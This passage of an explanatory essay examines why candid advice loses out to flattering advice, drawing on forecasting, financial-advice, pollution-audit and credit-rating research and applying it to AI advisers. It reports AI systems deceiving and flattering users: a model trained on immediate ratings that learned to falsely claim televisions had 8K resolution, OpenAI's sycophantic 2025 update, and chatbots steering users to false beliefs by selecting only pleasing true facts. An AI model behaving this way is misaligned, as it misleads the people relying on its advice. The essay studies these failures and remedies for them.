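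Rail and road differ less clearly in their cost forecasts. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, which draws on the same group's research, puts the average inaccuracy in cost forecasts at 45 per cent for rail, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads. Nearly nine in ten projects in the group's earlier research overran their budgets, so road planners seem to have been too optimistic as well, but about costs rather than traffic.

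#### Error, deliberate optimism or selection

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues asked in the subtitle of their earlier study of costs, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, whether the cause was error or lie. For rail traffic, they conclude that the forecasts were too consistently high to be honest mistakes. Among the explanations they collected for the errors in 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were the second most common for rail. The leading explanations for roads were technical, such as out-of-date traffic counts and land that was not developed as planned.

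This evidence of intent is suggestive but not strong. The explanations came partly from project managers and partly from researchers, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two. Other transport researchers, including Eliasson and Fosgerau, have objected to inferring motives mainly from the gap between forecast and outcome. People can also be sincerely too optimistic about their own projects, especially when they think about the details of the plan and forget how similar plans turned out.

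Selection could also inflate the forecasts, even if nobody lies or is optimistic. Suppose ten cities each propose a railway that would carry 10 million passengers a year. Their forecasts are unbiased, but the errors have a standard deviation of 4 million, roughly in line with the spread of the road forecasts. If the government funds the line with the highest forecast, that forecast will average about 16.2 million, which is 62 per cent too high. With only three cities, it would be about 34 per cent too high. The same thing happens when a company shops around for a credit rating. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that rail projects usually compete harder for funds than road projects do, so selection might explain part of the difference between rail and road forecasts.

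All three causes probably contributed. In each case the optimistic forecast gets the money, but the remedies differ. Punishing dishonest forecasters would not stop a government from picking the most optimistic of ten honest ones.

### Investment advice from people and from AI

Investors saving for retirement face a similar delay, and the ups and downs of the market can make small flaws in the advice hard to notice. Suppose an adviser recommends a fund that costs an extra percentage point a year, so that savings grow at 4 per cent instead of 5. The client is unlikely to notice the difference in any one year, but after thirty years will have 25 per cent less.

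Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested whether advisers correct clients' mistakes. They trained people to pose as clients with different investments and visit financial advisers. Some were chasing recent returns, a mistake that suits advisers because it generates business. Others held investments that earn advisers little, either a lot of shares in one company, which is risky, or cheap index funds, which are sensible. An adviser who simply agreed with clients would have approved of everything, while one who cared only about clients' interests would have discouraged all but the index funds.

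The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns, and they pushed expensive, actively managed funds even on clients who arrived with a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. The second result does not fit well with the idea that markets reward agreement, because these advisers contradicted clients who were right. They seem to have agreed or disagreed depending on which earned them more in fees.

The market had still not driven these advisers out. In a statement published by Democrats on the US House oversight committee, Schoar explained that honest advisers may struggle to compete when many customers know little about finance, because others can attract those customers with exaggerated claims. An AI company would have the same reason to recommend expensive funds if it earned commissions on the products its AI recommended, but not if it charged a flat subscription.

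#### Biases from training data

AI models can give flawed investment advice even when they earn no fees from it. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot how to invest $10,000. They sent 270 prompts, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk, and compared the recommended portfolios with a cheap fund that tracks the world's stock markets.

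All three models recommended riskier portfolios than the benchmark. They put over 93 per cent of the share money into American companies, compared with 59 per cent in the world fund. Up to 28 per cent went into the three shares that people had recently traded most, compared with 9 per cent in the benchmark. More than half went into individual shares or actively managed funds, and the fees were higher. About 95 per cent of the answers included a disclaimer.

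An early test of the portfolios failed to expose most of their risk. Winder and colleagues followed prices from July 2023 to January 2025. Copilot's portfolios did significantly worse than the benchmark after adjusting for volatility, but those from ChatGPT and Gemini did not. Technology shares had risen strongly, partly because of excitement about AI, so an investor who held too many of them and checked after 18 months would have concluded that the advice was sound.

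The investors in the prompts stated no beliefs about which shares would do well, so this isn't evidence of sycophancy. Winder and colleagues attribute the biases to the models' training data, in which American and technology companies appear often. Alder's optimism about pension returns could have a similar source, and its makers might never notice it. When the prompt told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification, its chasing of popular shares fell to about the benchmark's level, but American companies still made up about 80 per cent of the share investments. Users also have to know about such mistakes before they can ask a model to avoid them.

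The main tests used models from 2023. Winder and colleagues repeated the basic test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and again found more risk than in the benchmark, and even greater concentration in a few industries. Larger models may do better on some of these problems. *Behavioral Economics of AI* ran classic psychology experiments on several families of models and reports that advanced large models often answer rationally when the task is about beliefs, but their answers become more human-like when it is about preferences.

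### What experiments have tested

No published experiment seems to test whether people are quicker to drop an AI adviser when its bad news concerns the distant future. Such an experiment would warn people about a loss due in one year or in twenty and keep everything else the same. The claim that long-term advice is especially vulnerable therefore rests on models and evidence from older markets.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came closest by changing when raters judge an AI's advice. They trained small Llama models to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger Llama model played the shoppers. For example, a shopper who wanted a television with 8K resolution could buy one of three televisions or none. A purchase that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable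 option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

When raters gave feedback straight after the conversation, training steadily made shoppers more satisfied but their purchases worse. In the main test, the average score fell below zero, meaning that shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When raters first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, training improved both satisfaction and the quality of purchases. Models trained on this hindsight feedback also did better in a study with real users.

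The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This matters because, as *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* argues, companies train models mostly on judgements of single sessions and rarely measure longer-run results. But while it is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, simulating the mayor's pension fund requires assuming a rate of return, and Alder and Birch disagree about whether to assume 4 per cent or 7.

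Thinking about long-term goals can change which answers people prefer. In one study in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people chose between two kinds of answers to personal questions, some from ordinary AI models and some from models retrained to act less like an oracle. They chose the retrained models' answers 46 per cent of the time by default, but 53 per cent when asked to consider the goal of self-discovery. Both figures are close to half, and the second is only just statistically different from half. Still, a company might reduce the penalty for candour by asking customers what they want in the long run before it answers.

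Other studies look at time but don't settle the question. Ibrahim and colleagues followed users for three weeks, but did not vary when the results of the advice would arrive. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines how people blame several AI advisers when feedback comes late, but over a series of games rather than years. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested models instead of users and found that some reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to think about the future. So a company can probably build an adviser that takes the long view, but the study doesn't show whether customers would keep it.

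### Ways to judge long-range advice sooner

People can sometimes judge a thirty-year forecast before the thirty years are up. They can check it against early results, test the adviser on old cases, or combine the adviser's record across many clients. Each method could do a lot to protect candid advisers, and AI makes the last two much easier.

#### Early results

In the calculation above, a bonus of about one yearly fee would make candour profitable if a check after three years settled who was right. If the check came after twenty years, the bonus would have to be about 1,000 yearly fees. Most long-range forecasts imply something about the next few years, but informative early results are hard to find. Three years of investment returns barely distinguish a long-run average return of 4 per cent from one of 7 per cent, and 18 months of returns made risky portfolios look safe. The number of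 retired workers, their average age and the city's wage bill are much steadier. If Alder's model were wrong about those after three years, the council would have good reason to doubt the rest of its forecast.

Early results also help only if somebody acts on them. In Denmark, road traffic fell after the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters assumed the decline would last, but traffic boomed again in the 1980s. Over about a decade, the average error in Danish road forecasts grew from 3 per cent to 55 per cent, because forecasters kept using assumptions that new data had already contradicted. The mayor may be even slower to react, because she has a reason to want a high forecast, while the Danish forecasters had no obvious reason to want low ones.

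#### Old cases

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend *reference class forecasting*, which starts from the results of similar past projects instead of the details of the new one. A city planning its first underground line would collect the records of comparable lines, see how far their traffic fell short of the forecasts, and adjust its own forecast accordingly. If its planners expected 10 million passengers a year and had no reason to think themselves better than their predecessors, they would use the rail figures above to lower their forecast to about 5 million.

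Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He realised that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on despite this forecast and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. Past cases can therefore provide an accurate forecast early on without making people more willing to accept it.

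AI advisers are easier to test this way than people. A council could give Alder and Birch the 1990s accounts of 500 pension funds, ask for thirty-year forecasts, and compare the answers with what happened. No human adviser could do that much work or forget the last thirty years. But an AI model's training data may include what happened, so the testers would need to disguise the funds, choose obscure ones, or use a model trained only on older text. Even then, a good score would show only that the adviser could forecast those thirty years, and markets may behave differently over the next thirty.

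In the earlier test, the same question is asked twice, first by someone posing as the mayor and then by someone posing as her opponent. The council could run this test in minutes because it doesn't require waiting to see how the advice turns out.

#### Combined records

A single disappointing railway is weak evidence of bias, because any forecast can go wrong. The forecasts for the 25 rail projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' main analysis show a clear bias, even though the individual errors varied widely. An AI model that advises millions of people could quickly build up a record of many forecasts. A public record would also change the incentives in the calculation above, because a company could profit from being right even about clients it had lost.

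Combining cases helps only if their errors are largely independent. A thousand pension funds that hold similar shares will rise and fall together. If their yearly returns have a correlation of 0.8, averaging across all thousand reduces the standard deviation by only about 11 per cent compared with one fund. A forecaster's record on a thousand pension funds over three years would be barely more informative than its record on one. Forecasts about different things, such as passenger numbers, building costs and school enrolment, would reveal a habit of optimism much sooner.

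Companies also replace AI models within a few years, sometimes within months, so no model will be on sale long enough to build a twenty-year record. A company's own record might still be informative if it trained each new model in much the same way, but a change in training could suddenly make an adviser more agreeable, as OpenAI's April 2025 update did. Rerunning the same past cases on every new version would detect such a change before the mayor relied on that version.

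## Arrangements under which unwelcome advice survives

Old cases could show the council which adviser forecasts better, but the mayor could still renew Alder's contract. Yet some buyers keep paying for advice they dislike. Whether they do seems to depend on who chooses and pays the adviser, who loses money if the advice is wrong, whether anyone independent checks it, and whether the buyer agrees to accept the answer before hearing it.

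### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a market for audits, where researchers could randomly change the arrangement. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required an annual environmental audit of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

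The scheme's safeguards required auditors to have relevant degrees, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off firms that filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one would have cost a typical textile plant about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

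In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system with four parts.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
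- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

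Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of auditors' readings within the legal limit over the colleges' | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
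| Colleges' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

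Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but air pollution did not clearly change. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the experiment, puts the overall reduction at 28 per cent. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

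Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits the way the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power over 70 per cent of the time when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed what plants did mainly where the plants expected somebody to act on the reports.

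#### Which part of the system worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the repeat visits. Without the visits, an auditor could keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well. A randomly assigned auditor still needs a fee that covers the cost of measuring.

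When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old. This is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. A council that copied only the cheapest part of the package would not know whether that part works on its own.

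Even the old market had some demand for candour. In a companion paper, the same team found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Evidently, too few customers were willing to pay for accuracy to keep the market's auditors honest.

According to J-PAL, Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say in who audits whom. Duflo and colleagues roughly estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the repeat visits began to collude with auditors.

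#### Advice for someone else to read

The plants bought audits because the regulator required them, and they probably knew roughly how much they polluted. So the experiment is evidence about advice that a buyer has to show to someone else. A mayor who has to present a forecast to her council is in a similar position. The council could choose the adviser by lottery, pay a fixed fee, and have another AI redo a random part of the work.

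The Gujarat system offers little to a person asking a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, because she has no council and nobody else can choose the chatbot for her.

A drawback of random assignment is that it stops good advisers, as well as bad ones, from winning more clients. If Birch and Alder each got half the cities by lot, Birch's maker would gain nothing from forecasting better. In Gujarat, the accuracy bonus restored some of the reward that random assignment had removed.

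### Credit ratings paid for by investors

Credit ratings can be used to test whether who pays for advice is enough, alone, to change it. If agencies flatter whoever pays them, their ratings should be stricter when investors pay than when the companies issuing the bonds do.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) began in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category and occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a high rating.

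Higher credit ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies which charged issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to those paid by investors. One possible reason is that companies share private information with an agency they have hired. Lee et al. (2021) mention that the agencies make this argument themselves, but also cite three studies that favour payment by investors.

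*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) suggests that the choice of agency matters more than who pays. It compares the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three agencies that charge issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

These results may be mixed partly because investors also have a stake in the ratings. An investor who owns a bond wants its rating to rise, and one who has bet against it wants it to fall. American regulators penalised Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it didn't know its clients' investments. *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) reports an experiment in which investor-paid ratings tended to favour the position the client already held. Charging investors instead of issuers therefore replaces one interested customer with another. In Gujarat, by contrast,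 the money came from a fund with no stake in any particular plant's result.

### When a wrong answer costs the buyer money

A buyer who loses money if the advice is wrong has good reason to want the truth. Life insurers, for example, invest customers' premiums in bonds and lose money when those bonds default. Yet many have been paying for ratings that understate the risk.

Rating agencies show private ratings only to the investors who pay for them. American life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025, according to *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026). The growth followed a 2017 proposal to change how much capital insurers must hold against each bond. The rules base that amount on the bond's rating, so a high rating saves the insurer money whether or not the bond is safe. The insurers facing the largest increases in required capital turned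 to private ratings the most.

Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The difference was equivalent to a rating one notch (the smallest step on the scale) too high, or three notches among bonds rated as relatively safe. The Royal Gazette reported that Columbia University researchers put the gap at two to three notches. KBRA's *Private Credit* disputes the Columbia study, but KBRA is one of the main agencies that sell private ratings.

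The insurers don't seem to have been fooled. Privately rated bonds paid them about 1.26 percentage points more interest a year than similar bonds with public ratings, partly because they were harder to sell and partly because they were riskier. Insurers could know the real risk and still buy a flattering rating, because its main use was to satisfy the regulator. A buyer who bears the loss wants accurate advice when making a decision, but not necessarily when the advice is for showing to someone else.

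#### Catastrophe models

Insurers also buy catastrophe models, which simulate hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters to estimate how much insurers might have to pay in claims. An insurer whose model understates the danger will charge too little for cover and then have to pay the claims. That gives it a much stronger reason to want bad news than a mayor who will have retired before the pension fund runs out of money.

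But disasters are rare, so even this buyer may take a long time to discover that its model is wrong. Suppose a storm that would cost an insurer $100 million has a 2 per cent chance of striking each year. Covering the expected cost takes $2 million a year in premiums, but an insurer whose model puts the chance at only 1 per cent charges $1 million and takes customers from its more careful rivals. There is an 82 per cent chance that no such storm will strike in the next ten years. If none does, the insurer will look better run than its rivals for the whole decade, and its managers may collect their bonuses and leave.

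Insurers may also show the results of these models to regulators as proof that they hold enough capital, which creates the same temptation to seek favourable results as private ratings do. There are still good reasons to expect more demand for candour in this market than in most, but they are arguments about incentives, which are much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

#### Making the adviser share the loss

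The adviser's maker could bear some of the loss too. Suppose that, under its contract with the council, the maker pays $1,000 times the square of the difference, in percentage points, between the forecast annual return and the actual one. As before, assume the fund's true average is 4 per cent and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 10 points. Forecasting 4 per cent would cost Birch's maker $100,000 a year on average, and forecasting 7 would cost Alder's maker $109,000.

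The incentive works even though a few years of returns can't show which forecast is right, as the earlier calculation found. From the first year, a company that believed the true figure was 4 per cent would expect to lose $9,000 a year by saying 7. The council could raise the charge until that expected loss exceeded what the company would gain by pleasing the mayor.

The arrangement has drawbacks. The mayor would have to sign a contract that rewards an adviser for disappointing her. The basic fee would have to cover the $100,000 that even the best forecaster would pay on average, plus something for the risk. The arrangement also wouldn't correct a company that sincerely believed in 7 per cent, at least until its losses had mounted.

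### Independent checks

A second adviser paid by someone else can improve advice even when it is no better than the first, because it makes bad news riskier to hide. Qin and Zhou found Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, less accurate than S&P. But Xia (2014) found in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* that when Egan-Jones began rating a company that S&P already rated, S&P's own ratings became more responsive to credit risk. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, managers also volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially if other agencies tended to inflate its ratings.

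Expecting scrutiny can have a similar effect. In the experiment with investor-paid ratings, the ratings leaned less towards the client's position when the rated company had sophisticated investors who were likely to examine them.

Private ratings escape most of this scrutiny because so few people see them. To compensate, insurance regulators now require insurers to submit the agency's reasoning for each private rating. Since 2024, they have treated a bond without it as rated roughly CCC, a grade close to default, for which the insurer must hold far more capital. Since January 2026, they have also been able to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable. Drexler and Polacek's data end in 2025, too early to show the full effect of these rules.

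Organizations that check others also need oversight. Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into whether senior people at Egan-Jones had put improper commercial pressure on its ratings.

Most conversations with an AI are as private as these ratings. If Alder gives the mayor a figure of 7 per cent, nobody else has to know what she asked or what Alder left out. A council that wanted to check the advice would have to require her to hand over the whole exchange, including any earlier versions of the question.

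### Agreeing to listen before the answer is known

People may find it easier to accept candour in advance than when the bad news arrives. Before the mayor made her promise, she would probably have agreed that the city needed an honest forecast, but now a request for one threatens her.

Payment is the simplest thing to settle in advance. Duflo and colleagues mention that in 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay them upfront. An agency that already has its fee has less to fear from giving a disappointing rating, though it may still worry about the next contract. Auditors in Gujarat's new system similarly received a flat fee regardless of what they found.

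A longer contract would protect the adviser further. In the earlier calculation, the candid adviser lost clients faster, and so needed a bonus of 3.6 times the yearly fee to come out ahead over five years. If the mayor instead signs a five-year contract that she can't cancel, both advisers are guaranteed the same fees, and any bonus for accuracy means the candid one earns more.

Even if a contract binds the mayor to pay Birch, she could leave Birch's report in a drawer and ask Alder for another. She could make this harder by agreeing at the start that the report will go to the council on a fixed date, whatever it concludes. She would need to make that agreement with someone who could enforce it, since a promise to herself would be easy to break.

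### What AI companies and their critics have tried

These conditions help distinguish measures that make an AI model less sycophantic from measures that make candour more profitable. A company can make its model less sycophantic and still face the same pressure to reverse the change.

#### Published rules and tests before release

OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update it withdrew in April 2025. Critics could quote the rule, but it evidently didn't outweigh the favourable user data.

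OpenAI later promised to block releases over bad behaviour, including hallucination and deception. It had previously tested for these mostly to track overall progress. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to list known limitations when it announced updates.

Such tests change the product for the better, because a model that fails might never reach the public. But OpenAI chooses the testers, pays them and decides what counts as a failure, much as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. It also still gains when users return more often. The incentive would change if someone else assigned the testers, and the testers rechecked the model at random after release and published their findings. Customers who cared about candour could then act on the results.

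#### Settings that ask for criticism

*Position*, the 2026 paper on models optimised for well-being, proposes that every provider offer at least one widely available mode that aims at users' long-term interests. Users could choose whether the AI acts as a concierge that follows instructions, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to justify its objections, and the user could overrule it. Companies would judge the mode by later results, such as whether people regretted a decision or made progress towards their goals.

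A setting like this mainly changes the product, and only for the people who turn it on. If many people turned it on, it could also change companies' incentives, because they could then win those customers by being more candid. But as the paper points out, companies that charge by use or aim to retain users still profit from continued conversation, even when a person would be better off talking less.

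The setting is also like a commitment that the user can cancel at any time. The mayor might choose the coach in January, hear about the 4 per cent in February and switch to the concierge. The paper recommends that users keep this freedom because heavy-handed guidance can put people off, and that seems right for private life. For public decisions, the council could control the setting on officials' accounts and require a recorded reason for changing it.

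#### Independent rankings

A public ranking can change the incentive directly, because a company that ranks poorly may lose customers. Whether it rewards candour depends on what it measures. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and in the data discussed earlier, voters tended to choose the more agreeable answer, so a company that wants to climb the ranking has some reason to make its model more agreeable.

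A better ranking would ask each model the same question from opposite sides, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, and this test is cheap to run. But companies could train their models on questions that stayed the same from year to year, so the testers would need to keep changing the questions and to test, without warning, the models customers actually use. The testers would also need funding from someone other than the companies they rank, to avoid the conflict of interest that credit rating agencies face when they are paid by the issuers they rate.

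#### Lawmakers and courts

At a 2025 US Senate hearing on chatbots, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that they "are frequently designed to tell users what they want to hear" (quoted in Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*). A hearing can embarrass companies but does not oblige them to do anything.

Lawsuits can reduce a company's incentive to tell users what they want to hear, because it may have to pay damages. The wrongful-death cases against OpenAI gave it a financial reason to make ChatGPT less validating. But a court needs a serious harm that it can trace to particular conversations. A lawsuit over a pension shortfall thirty years after a forecast would be very weak, because the decisions of several mayors and a recession could also have contributed. Liability therefore discourages bad advice mostly where the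 harm comes soon.

### Why a rule against false statements is not enough

A law that forbade AI advisers to state falsehoods would still leave them able to mislead people. Chandra and colleagues show why, using a model of a person who reasons perfectly from what she hears.

To illustrate the model with the mayor's case, suppose the pension promise is unaffordable, but she starts out thinking it equally likely to be affordable or not. In each round, she says either that it is affordable or that it isn't, with a probability equal to her current confidence in that answer. The adviser looks at two true facts about the fund, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the right answer, and tells her one of them. She then revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

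A candid adviser picks one of the two facts at random, so it gives her a reassuring one 40 per cent of the time. An agreeable adviser picks whichever fact supports what she has just said. If she says the promise looks affordable, it gives her a reassuring fact unless both are discouraging, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time. She therefore hears a reassuring fact 64 per cent of the time, even though the adviser tells her only true facts.

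If she assumes the adviser picks facts at random, each reassuring fact multiplies her odds that the promise is affordable by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more reassuring facts than discouraging ones, she is over 99 per cent sure that the promise is affordable, when it is not. As she becomes surer, she says more often that it is affordable, so the adviser looks more often for a fact to support her, which makes her surer still.

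Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the person became at least 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. This happened less often when the adviser was limited to true statements than when it could invent facts, so a rule against falsehood helps. But it still happened significantly more often than with a candid adviser, even when the adviser limited to true statements chose its facts to please in only a tenth of its replies.

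#### What a warning adds

A law could also require companies to warn users about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic adviser works and estimates from its replies how sycophantic it is. She was misled far less often. But an adviser that selected true facts to please her in at least a fifth of its replies still misled her more often than a candid one did. It also misled her more often than an adviser that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

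The remaining danger to such a user is small. A standard result in probability limits how often a person who reasons correctly, from a correct understanding of her source, can become very sure of something false. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can reach 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood in no more than about 1 per cent of conversations. With hundreds of millions of users, that could still be many people. Most of the protection in this model comes from the warning, but real users are unlikely to understand their adviser so well or reason so carefully.

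The model also gives its user no source except the adviser, while the mayor could get help from the fund's accounts or her treasurer. Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers for convenience, so the simulations show that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs.

#### Requiring the same facts for everyone

In the model, an adviser that had to report both facts every time couldn't choose which to disclose. Real advice draws on too many facts to list, but a regulator can require advisers to report the important ones. Gujarat's auditors had to fill in a standard form covering a fixed set of pollutants. Because they couldn't leave out an awkward reading, many made up a false one instead, and it took repeat visits to catch them.

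A rule for AI advice on pensions would likewise need both a standard form and a check. It could require every adviser to state the fund's average return over the past thirty years, the return its forecast assumes, and what would happen to the city if future returns matched the past. Alder would then have to show the mayor the past return of 4 per cent beside the 7 per cent it assumes, and the council could check the past return against the fund's accounts in an afternoon.
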